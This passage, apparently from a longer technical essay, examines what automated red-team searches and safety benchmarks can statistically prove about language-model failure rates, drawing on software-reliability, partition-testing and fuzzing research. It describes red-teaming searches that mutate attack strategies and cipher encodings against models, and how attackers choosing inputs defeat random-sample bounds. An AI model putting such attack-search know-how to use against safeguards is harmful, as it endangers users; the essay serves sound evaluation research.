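According to *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), most neural networks, including recurrent ones, have a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. But this constant can be too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can double a change, the layers' constants multiply to 1,024, and a margin of 0.1 then requires a covering radius below 0.0001.

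### Estimating L from tests

A tester without access to the weights might estimate L by dividing the difference in severity between each pair of tests by the distance between them and taking the largest ratio. Shihab and Afrin did this for the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and got 0.46, but they point out that this is only a lower bound on the true constant.

L has to hold for every pair of tests, including untested pairs. Suppose two tests 0.04 apart both score 0.1. The estimated L is 0, which suggests that the score does not change between them. If an untested point halfway between them scores 0.9, the true L is at least 40. More tests can raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, but they cannot show that it is high enough.

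Underestimating the steepest slope can make the limit on severity false, whereas overestimating it only makes the limit more cautious. Ruan and colleagues describe a shortcut that multiplies the steepest slope found so far by a safety factor. They show that this estimate reaches a valid value as the number of tests approaches infinity, but after any finite number of tests, a steeper slope may still lie in a gap between them.

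### Why the theorem is hard to apply to prompts

On Munshi and colleagues' grid, the natural distance between two prompts is the difference in their indirection and authority scores. Two very different prompts can therefore be at distance 0. For example, a direct request for a cake recipe and a direct request for malware can both score 0 on both axes. If the model's answers to them differ in severity, no value of L can bound that difference, because L × 0 is 0.

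To avoid this, a developer could define the severity of a grid position as the worst result of any prompt at that position. Severity might then change smoothly across the grid, but checking even one position would raise the original problem on a smaller scale, because the tester would have to bound the severity of the result for every prompt there, including the malware request and all its rewordings.

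Shihab and Afrin's own grid, with its five kinds of edit at five strengths, gives an idea of what happens when the axes are categories. They defined the distance between two cells as 1 if the kinds differed, plus a quarter for each step in strength. They then entered an assumed residual of 0.02 and their estimate of L into the formula. For audits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cells, the covering radius stayed at 1 and the result stayed at:

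0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48

The radius fell to 0 and the result to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were included. Shihab and Afrin don't present 0.02 as a guarantee. A radius of 0 between cells means every cell has a check, but a cell can still contain many different edits to many different maths problems.

Another option is to measure distance between the prompts themselves, for instance by counting the words that differ. An untested prompt is then at least one word away from any tested one. A margin of 0.1 therefore requires that no single-word change raise severity by more than 0.1, which is hard to believe because adding "not" can reverse a request.

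Even if severity changed very little with each word, there would be too many prompts to test. Suppose changing one word could alter severity by at most 0.02. A margin of 0.1 would then require every possible prompt to differ from a tested one by at most five words. For ten-word prompts and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this would take at least 4 × 10¹⁷ tests. Most of those prompts would be nonsense, but the tester couldn't ignore them, since attackers also use meaningless strings.

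Abrupt changes make L large even where distance is well defined. Wicker and colleagues tested a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights. In one 12,544-pixel image, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

That result is about images, but language models can also respond very differently to prompts in neighbouring cells, as GPT-4o-mini did in Mitra's tests with hypothetical requests in cipher. Attack style and encoding are categories, so a tester cannot move between such cells in small steps to check that severity changes gradually.

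The judge can also add jumps. If it returns only "safe" or "unsafe", severity switches between 0 and 1 however gradually the answers change, and no L holds across such a switch on a continuous scale of inputs. Scores with more levels make the jumps smaller, but the scores from both of Munshi and colleagues' judges still included yes-or-no verdicts. If answers to the same prompt vary randomly, the prompt has no single severity until the tester defines one, such as the average over all possible answers.

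A developer can avoid these problems by restricting what the system accepts. If a chatbot takes only questions from a fixed menu of 5,000 and always gives the same answer to each, a tester can check every answer. The covering radius is then 0, so L no longer matters. Provided the judge scored every answer correctly, the worst failure the tester found is the worst one the chatbot can produce.

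## From covered cells to a failure rate

Few developers can limit a system to a fixed menu of questions, so most cannot rule out a severe failure. They can still try to show that a user's next request is very unlikely to cause a failure. A failure map doesn't contain this probability. To calculate it, a developer has to know how often users' requests land in each cell and how often requests there fail.

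### Why the share of failing cells is not a probability

For a grid of M cells, let wᵢ be the share of users' requests that fall in cell i, and let λᵢ be the share of those requests that fail. Then:

overall failure rate = w₁ × λ₁ + w₂ × λ₂ + … + w_M × λ_M

The weights add up to 1. They are a coarse version of the operational profile.

Failure coverage leaves out the weights and the rates. Suppose a grid has 100 cells, and one of them, plain everyday questions, receives 90% of all requests. The other 99 cells share the remaining 10%. Two chatbots fail in different places:

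| | Where it fails | Failure coverage | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5% of requests in the popular cell | 1% | 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% |
| Chatbot B | 5% of requests in each of the other 99 cells | 99% | 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% |

Chatbot A fails its users nine times as often as chatbot B, although its map has one failing cell and B's has 99.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculated both kinds of average for real classifiers. They divided the possible inputs into small cells and estimated the error rate in each. For a program that labelled points on a square, the plain average over cells was 0.30%, but the weighted average was 0.49% because the errors clustered where inputs were common. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the plain average was 10.7% and the weighted average was 3.7%.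 Treating all cells alike can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is.

Even if every request in an untested cell fails, the cell can add no more than its own weight to the overall failure rate. The 173 empty cells on the GPT-5-Mini map can add at most 0.1 percentage points if they receive 0.1% of users' requests, but up to 30 points if they receive 30%. The published coverage of 72.32% is the same in both cases. A developer with access to user traffic could estimate the actual share by running the descriptor on a random sample of logged requests.

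### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from actual use, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester can reject any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

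The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean requests the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

To see what this means for a map, suppose the testers of a 625-cell grid spread 15,000 tests evenly, which gives 24 per cell. Suppose also that each test is an independent random draw from the requests that users send in that cell, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The real GPT-5-Mini search met none of these conditions. If every test came back clean, these limits would apply:

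| Clean tests per cell | Tests in all | Limit for one cell chosen in advance | Limit for all cells at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 24 | 15,000 | 12% | 33% |
| 9,429 | 5.9 million | 0.03% | 0.1% |

One clean test in a cell rules out only failure rates above 95%, yet it is enough to count the cell as visited.

The last column is higher because it covers 625 claims together. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 31 of them could be. To keep the chance of any error at 5%, the tester replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/625, or 0.00008.

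If the tester instead ignores the grid, draws 15,000 requests from actual use and finds no failures, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.02%. The same number of tests gives a far lower limit because the claim is weaker. A cell that receives one request in 10,000 could fail every time without exceeding the limit. In a service with ten million requests a day, the limit also allows 2,000 failures a day.

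### What the limit assumes

The 15,000 queries behind the GPT-5-Mini map produced no failures either, but they don't support an upper limit of 0.02% on the failure rate, because mutated prompts are neither independent nor representative of what users type.

A developer might reply that the search was designed to cause failures, which makes it a harder test than ordinary use. If the search's prompts caused failures at least as often as users' prompts, an upper limit on the search's failure rate would also hold for ordinary use, but someone would have to measure whether they did. A search focused on disguised requests for malware could easily miss a chatbot's tendency to give wrong drug doses in reply to plain questions.

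Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish two kinds of testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults in order to remove them. In operational testing, the tester imitates normal use and waits for failures to appear. Debug testing, which includes quality-diversity search, may improve a program faster, but it provides no defensible estimate of how reliable the program has become. It may also waste effort on failures that users would hardly ever meet. For this reason, in some of the cases that Frankl and colleagues analyse, the method that finds failures most readily leaves the program less reliable than another method would.

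The judge has to be reliable as well. If it misses half of all failures, the limit of 0.02% doubles to 0.04%. Not knowing how much it misses is worse. *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) shows that in that case more testing cannot always raise confidence as high as an assessor would like. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chatbot produces a type of harm that its judge cannot recognise. Clean results can't reduce that 10%, so the assessor can never be more than 90% sure that the chatbot is safe.

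### What a clean benchmark is worth

Most safety evaluations of language models use fixed sets of prompts, called benchmarks, and they are much smaller than 15,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result on such a benchmark should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, one half as high as the other. A clean result always favours the lower rate, but the strength of this evidence depends on how common the harm is. These are the results for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark:

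| Higher of the two rates | Chance of a clean result at that rate | How strongly a clean result favours the lower rate | Clean prompts needed to favour it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 times | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a benchmark of 520 prompts will almost certainly produce at least one. If the rate is 0.01%, or even twice that, the benchmark will probably produce none. A result of no harmful answers in 520 prompts supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate, and Kaur recommends that developers publish this limit instead of reporting only that they observed no harm.

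The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially considers the two rates equally likely. The regulator then needs 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can be adequate for common harms but fall far short for rare, catastrophic ones. The claim about rare harms is better supported. Even the lower rate in the first row of the table is 0.5%, or one harmful answer in 200, which few people would call safe.

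Kaur also finds that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour a lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520. But a clean run can't cancel out a known failure, since even one harmful answer disproves any claim that the model never gives them.

**Similar prompts.** These calculations treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree (0 for not at all, 1 for completely), then:

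effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With families of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that using this effective number in the formula for independent trials is only an approximation.

The correction could be large for a quality-diversity search, because nearly every prompt is a variation on another. The search on GPT-5-Mini started from 100 seeds, so each seed had about 150 descendants on average. Even if the seeds had been random requests from users and ρ were only 0.1, the 15,000 queries would be equivalent to about 940 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.02% to 0.3%.

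Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt. Readers can use these figures to estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts can draw a harmful answer, but they can't work out the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

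Finding no failures on one distribution of prompts does not limit the failure rate on another, unless someone can show how the two are related. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 for textual similarity with each other, but only about 0.06 with the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

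### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Aviation engineers met the same obstacle decades earlier, because their target is often less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure.

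They then ask what a tester can conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the tester has no other information about the program, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion clean hours, the tester would first need to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. Similarly, 15,000 clean requests to a chatbot give roughly even odds that the next 15,000 will also be clean.

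Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

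Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by recording how reliability improved as they fixed bugs and extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

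They do identify an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Language models share some of this advantage, because a developer can run many conversations in parallel without waiting for users to send them. But someone or something still has to judge the answers. Kaur gives 100,000 trials as an example of a practical ceiling. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.003%. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure.

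Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make a program. Gaining confidence in the fix requires running the repaired program for a long time without failure. A developer who retrains a chatbot after finding failures therefore can't simply add the failure-free tests from before the retraining to those from after it.

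A good record with earlier products helps only a little. Suppose a company has used the same method n times and succeeded every time. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will succeed is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, this is 92%. Even that is generous, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

### Testing every cell or testing at random

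If failure rates depend on use, a tester might wonder whether the grid is useful. Software engineers spent years on this question in their work on partition testing, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries some from each. The alternative, random testing, ignores the classes.

In 1984, Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 classes, and partition testing ran one test in each class. Inputs in a few classes almost always caused failures, while inputs in the rest seldom did. Partition testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, changed the simulation's settings and got much the same result. With the original settings, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over the classes.

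The two chatbots on the 100-cell grid show how the choice of method can matter more than this. Suppose a tester has 100 tests and can either run one random request from each cell or draw all 100 from actual use. The chances of finding at least one failure are:

| | One test per cell | 100 random requests from use |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, fails in the popular cell | 5% | 99% |
| Chatbot B, fails in the 99 other cells | 99% | 39% |

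Testing every cell works well for chatbot B, whose failures are in cells that users rarely reach. For chatbot A, it uses 99 tests on harmless cells and only one on the cell where users have problems.

Weyuker and Jeng explained the pattern mathematically in 1991. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports their finding that partition testing does well when the partition concentrates failures in a class and can do many times worse than random testing when it doesn't. Weyuker and Jeng also found that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all classes are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

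Chen and Yu later extended this to classes of different sizes, provided that each class's share of the tests equals its share of the inputs. Suppose two cells each receive half of all requests and have failure rates of 0% and 10%, so the overall rate is 5%. Two random requests both pass with probability 0.95², or 90.25%. With one test in each cell, the probability is 1 × 0.9, or 90%, so testing each cell is slightly more likely to reveal the problem.

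Chen and Yu measured the size of a class by the number of possible inputs, but the mathematics is the same if size means share of use. So if a tester allocates 15,000 tests to cells in proportion to users' requests, draws at random within each cell, and finds no failures, they can still claim a limit of 0.02% on the overall failure rate. Equal allocation can't support that claim, because a cell that receives half of all requests might get only 24 tests. Even if it passed them all, its failure rate could be 12%, which would make the overall rate about 6%.

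Hamlet and Taylor object most strongly to using partition testing to build confidence. One clean test in each of 100 classes supports only a claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about 4.6 million clean random inputs. Choosing the classes well doesn't make up for that difference. They also warn that tests lose their value as evidence once they have helped to find and fix faults, because there is no reason to expect the remaining faults to be in the same places.

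Hamlet and Taylor still describe partitions as the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. The tester has to base the classes on suspected causes of failure, and dividing the inputs just for coverage brings little benefit. This is another reason to take a failure map's axes from a list of hazards.

Chen and colleagues list several objections to using the operational profile, or actual use, as the standard. Nobody knows the profile of a new product, it can change after release, and different users may have very different ones. Some researchers also argue that good software should behave acceptably in unusual situations, however rare. For example, a chatbot that fails only when someone reports an emergency might have a very low failure rate because such reports are rare.

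### Estimating the rate from cells

A grid can still help to estimate a failure rate if the developer samples at random within the cells. For a chatbot, the procedure could look like this:

1. Take a random sample of logged requests and use the descriptor to assign them to cells. The share in each cell is an estimate of its weight.
2. Draw requests at random from each cell, run them, and record the share that fails.
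3. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its weight and add up the results.
4. For cells without tests, assume that every request fails, and add their full weight.

The elites in the archive are no use in the second step, because the estimate needs typical results.

Zhao and colleagues developed a version of this procedure for classifiers. They make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate the weights from existing data, test random points within each cell, and calculate both an estimate of the overall error rate and an upper limit for it.

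The method relies on many assumptions, including that the data represent future use, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent. Many cells contain no labelled data. For these, the method treats the classifier's own most common answer in the cell as correct, so a cell that the classifier consistently gets wrong looks almost perfect.

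This may help explain why the cell-based estimate for the points in the square was 0.49%, with an upper limit only slightly higher, when the classifier made errors on 1.8% of an ordinary test set. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity. Zhao and colleagues see the lower figure as a sign that their method takes the classifier's robustness into account. A small test set could also account for some of the gap, but an assessor would want an explanation before relying on the lower figure.

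Images have too many dimensions for the method to test every cell, so it tests only the cells with the most weight. It might stop when those cells account for 99% of expected use and count the remaining 1% as failures. This is a sound way to handle incomplete coverage, but it adds a full percentage point to the estimated failure rate. A developer who needs to show a failure rate below 0.1% has to test cells that account for more than 99.9% of expected use.

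In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues build this method into a larger safety argument and try it on underwater and ground vehicles. They start with the hazards of the whole vehicle, work out how reliable each component must be, and compare that requirement with the estimated error rate. They prefer a rate to a worst-case guarantee because hardly any model gives the right answer to every possible variation of every input, and some risk is accepted in every practical application. A rate suits accidents, where the harm depends on how often errors happen.

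### Adding other evidence

Testing alone can't support a very low failure rate, so assessors look for other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or a long record of use elsewhere. With Bayesian methods, an assessor can include this evidence by describing the plausible failure rates with a probability distribution, called a prior, and updating it after the tests. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine a prior with random tests and the distribution of inputs. An assessor can recalculate the result if assumptions about the input distribution change.

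The choice of prior is a weak point because few people can justify an exact distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs allows.

Suppose that before any testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a chatbot's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The developer wants to claim a rate of at most 0.1%. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at 0.01% and the other 10% sits just above 0.1%, where the chatbot would violate the claim but still pass many tests. After n clean tests, confidence in the claim is at least:

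0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

After 1,000 clean tests, this is 95.7%. The rule of three would require about 3,000 clean tests for a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, though "confidence" means something different there.

The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial beliefs. If the assessor had started out 90% confident that the failure rate was at most 0.1%, the same rate as in the claim, no number of clean tests would raise that confidence. This is because, in the least favourable case, the good chatbots would fail at a rate of exactly 0.1% and the bad ones at a rate barely above it, and no test could tell them apart. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this kind of prior as the most conservative set of beliefs that fits the assessor's evidence.

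Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the related problem of how likely the system is to handle its next m requests without failure. With the same initial belief in a rate of at most 0.01%, and after 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 requests will also be clean is at least 88%. Without the tests, the guaranteed minimum would be 81%. The least favourable prior now places the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief at a rate of about 0.08%. A system with that rate has a fair chance of both passing 1,000 tests and failing soon afterwards. Further testing could never raise the guaranteed minimum above 90.5%, because the assessor's initial evidence didn't support any rate below 0.01%.

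According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the initial evidence is weak and test results may be correlated, more failure-free tests can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence. The assessor may interpret a long failure-free run as a sign that the system isn't quite good enough but succeeds in long streaks. This is a concern for any search whose prompts are variations on one another.

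Someone still has to justify the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini show that after running a program for 1,000 hours, a tester can claim a median of a million hours before failure only if they practically believed that figure already. A clean failure map might support such a belief, but only if its makers can show how often the same search finds failures in systems known to have them. Kaur wants the same check for red-team campaigns.

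### When someone chooses the inputs

Every calculation so far treats requests as random draws from a stable profile, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. If one type of prompt breaks a chatbot every time, and ordinary users send it once in ten million requests, it contributes 0.00001% to the overall failure rate. A test with 15,000 requests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who discovers the prompt can send nothing else and get a failure rate of 100%. If the attacker publishes it, the operational profile changes for everyone.

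Limits on individual cells don't solve this. The simultaneous limit of 33% in the earlier example would hold for an attacker who could choose a cell but then had to send a random request from it. Real attackers also choose the request, so even a cell with a failure rate of one in a million is dangerous if they can find a request that fails.

A developer can treat attacks separately in the overall rate. If a is the share of requests that come from attackers, then:

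overall rate = (1 − a) × rate in ordinary use + a × rate under attack

If the failure rate in ordinary use is at most 0.02%, attackers send 0.1% of requests, and every attack is assumed to succeed, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.12%. This may be acceptable for minor harms, provided the share of attacks stays that low. But in a service with ten million requests a day, this limit allows 10,000 successful attacks daily. If the harm is a usable set of instructions for a weapon, one success may be enough, so the developer has to estimate what a determined attacker could find instead of how often an average request fails.

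## What it means when the search stops finding failures

A quality-diversity search looks for failures, as a determined attacker does. A developer might therefore argue that because the search filled new cells for a while and then stopped, there must be little left to find. This argument from saturation needs no data on how people use the system, but it does need some reason to think that the search ran out of failures and not just out of ways to look for them.

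### A search that levelled off

Mitra's study of four language models shows how hard it is to tell why a search has stopped finding failures. Its grid of 216 cells sorts prompts by attack strategy, encoding and length. On most of the models, the search ran 30 prompts in each of 30 generations, or about 900 tests. The number of filled cells levelled off at 36 near generation 20. Mitra concluded that the budget was enough for this space of attacks and would need to grow only if the space did.

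The search may have stopped at 36 cells for a simpler reason. The software builds each prompt from a strategy and an encoding, and there are exactly 36 such pairs. If each pair always produces prompts of about the same length, it can fill only one cell, and the search will stop at 36 whatever the target model does. It could also reach 36 quickly, since a tester who picked pairs at random would need about 150 tests, or five generations, to see them all.

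But Mitra reports only that the search found at least ten pairs per model. The 36 cells could also come from a dozen pairs at three lengths each, with two thirds of the pairs missing from the archive, and the curve would be equally flat.

Some of the 180 empty cells may be impossible to fill. Others may be possible to fill, but not with these mutations, which can only recombine the software's templates. No mutation can replace the placeholder request with a specific one or start a real conversation. The "multi-turn" prompts are single messages written as if they were part of a longer exchange.

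The judge can also keep a search from making progress. It gave every answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same score, so no new prompt could replace a stored one, and the search could only choose at random which prompts to mutate. The archive would have looked just as stable if some of the prompts had been close to succeeding. Mitra writes in one place that more generations would not raise the score with these templates and this judge, but in another that the ceiling may be due to the small budget.

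Judging errors also made the search less effective. The estimated error rate of 12% is based on only 50 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 24%. When the judge misclassifies an ambiguous answer as a refusal, a prompt that had made some progress gets a score of 0 on the map, loses its place to another prompt, and never becomes the starting point for a better attack.

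The flat stretch is also short, lasting ten generations on three of the models. The search on the fourth, Devstral-small-2, ran for only 20 generations, so there is no data on whether the curve stayed flat after that.

### Estimating what is left from what turned up once

A tester can do better than judge a curve by eye. The quantity to estimate is the discovery probability, the chance that the next test reveals a kind of behaviour not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate, which bears the names of the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

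discovery probability ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 random prompts and sorts the answers into 40 kinds, five of which turned up only once. The estimated chance that the next answer will be a new kind is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, which is about once in 200 tests. If 30 of the 40 kinds had turned up only once, the estimate would be 3%, which suggests that the tester would have many more kinds still to find.

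We can see why this works by removing one of the 1,000 tests at random. The chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 999 is 5 ÷ 1,000, because five kinds were seen exactly once. Another test drawn in the same way should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The testing is done by a fuzzer, a tool that generates huge numbers of random inputs for a program and watches for crashes. A "species" can be a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed on it.

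Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. It found no crashes. Anyone watching the screen would have seen that the last new path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours of testing, but only 31 seconds old after 24 hours, as if discoveries were speeding up. The Good–Turing estimates show the opposite:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
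| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 0.0007% | 0.00008% |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |

The time since the last discovery is a poor guide because it depends on a single event. In this experiment, estimates based on it often changed by a factor of up to 10,000 within minutes.

A crash would count as a new species whether it occurred on an unseen path or a familiar one. The discovery probability is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new type of crash. A developer can report this limit after a search that found no failures.

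A related formula estimates how many kinds exist in total. If S is the number of kinds seen so far, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, then for a large number of tests:

total ≈ S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice. The formula gives a total of about 6,370, so the fuzzer seemed to have found 78% of the paths it could reach. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had dropped to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was almost 1,000 paths too high, judging by the later one, but it correctly indicated that it was too early to stop.

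### When the search learns as it goes

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A quality-diversity search breaks this assumption by design. When it stores a new elite, it starts to mutate it, so prompts that were very unlikely an hour ago may now be common. The earlier tests were therefore drawn from a distribution that the search no longer uses.

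Many fuzzers also use earlier results to choose later inputs. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and builds later inputs from it, while a blackbox fuzzer ignores what its earlier inputs did. In tests on six programs, Böhme initially found the estimates reasonably accurate for AFL, a greybox fuzzer.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk that remains in a greybox campaign. They attribute this to adaptive bias, which arises because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the campaign goes on. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

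Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators to correct for this. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) later tested two of them by running a greybox fuzzer on eight programs and comparing the estimates with the fuzzer's actual discovery rate. One estimator uses only the tests since the fuzzer last stored a new input. Its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program, and about 2,600 times too low on average. The other makes a separate estimate for each stored input and combines them. Its estimates were about 70 times too high on average, and those from an improved version were still about 33 times too high.

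A Good–Turing estimate that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe system, and one that is too high wastes testing time. Until someone has measured these errors for quality-diversity search on language models, a developer has little reason to trust an estimate taken directly from such a search.

A tester can partly avoid this problem by freezing the archive at the end of the search, generating a fresh batch of mutations from it, and storing none of them. Because the distribution of tests changes only when the archive does, these tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the estimate is valid for them. It gives the chance that one more mutation of the frozen archive reveals something new. It doesn't account for what the search might reach after two or three more discoveries, and the ability to build on earlier finds is the main reason to use MAP-Elites.

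### Curves that only look flat

The same doubts apply to estimates of the total. In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues examined week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 widely used programs. On an ordinary time axis, coverage always seems to approach a ceiling. When they plotted time on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by ten, they could identify a ceiling for only one of the 32 programs. For most of the others, coverage rose in a straight line.

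A straight line on that scale means that each tenfold increase in testing yields the same number of discoveries. Suppose a fuzzer reaches 100 new branches of a program between hour 1 and hour 10. It will reach another 100 between hour 10 and hour 100, but only four between hour 10 and hour 11. Someone watching during that hour would probably conclude that it had finished. The ten flat generations at the end of Mitra's runs are a similarly short observation period, because they increased total testing by only half.

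Liyanage and colleagues also tried seven formulas for the total on six real programs. They counted basic blocks, which are short stretches of code that always run from start to finish. The results for two of the programs were:

| | Blocks found in a day | Estimated totals after a day | Blocks found in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg (video) | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| gif2png (images) | 486 | 486 | 506 |

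For gif2png, all seven formulas incorrectly indicated that the fuzzer had found everything. Liyanage and colleagues call such estimates false peaks, after the points on a mountain that climbers mistake for the summit.

The formulas can be uninformative even without adaptive bias. A further experiment used simulated campaigns with independent draws and a known total. The formulas gave almost no information about the total until a campaign had found about a tenth of it. They became accurate to within 3% later, when the flattening was real, but a tester in the middle of a campaign can't be sure that this stage has arrived.

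In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose a more thorough test of 12 such formulas. The paper is a registered report, written before the experiment is run, so it contains no results. They plan to generate 100 large programs in which they know exactly what code a fuzzer can reach. On real programs, they will check whether the estimates change when they group the same tests into batches of different lengths. Batch length shouldn't matter if the formulas are reliable, but they cite an earlier study in which a similar change did. They also reject the common practice of taking a plateau as the true maximum, because new behaviours become exponentially harder to find.

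*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned follow-up study of a proposed rule for when to trust the estimates. The rule is to wait until the number of kinds seen exactly once is no greater than the number seen exactly twice. The hypothesis is that the fuzzer then has little left to learn from its own discoveries and adaptive bias is small. AFL had not reached that point after 24 hours on libjpeg-turbo, when it had seen 95 paths once and 42 twice. The plan is to compare greybox and blackbox fuzzers once they reach that point, but this study also has no results yet.

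### What to count on a failure map

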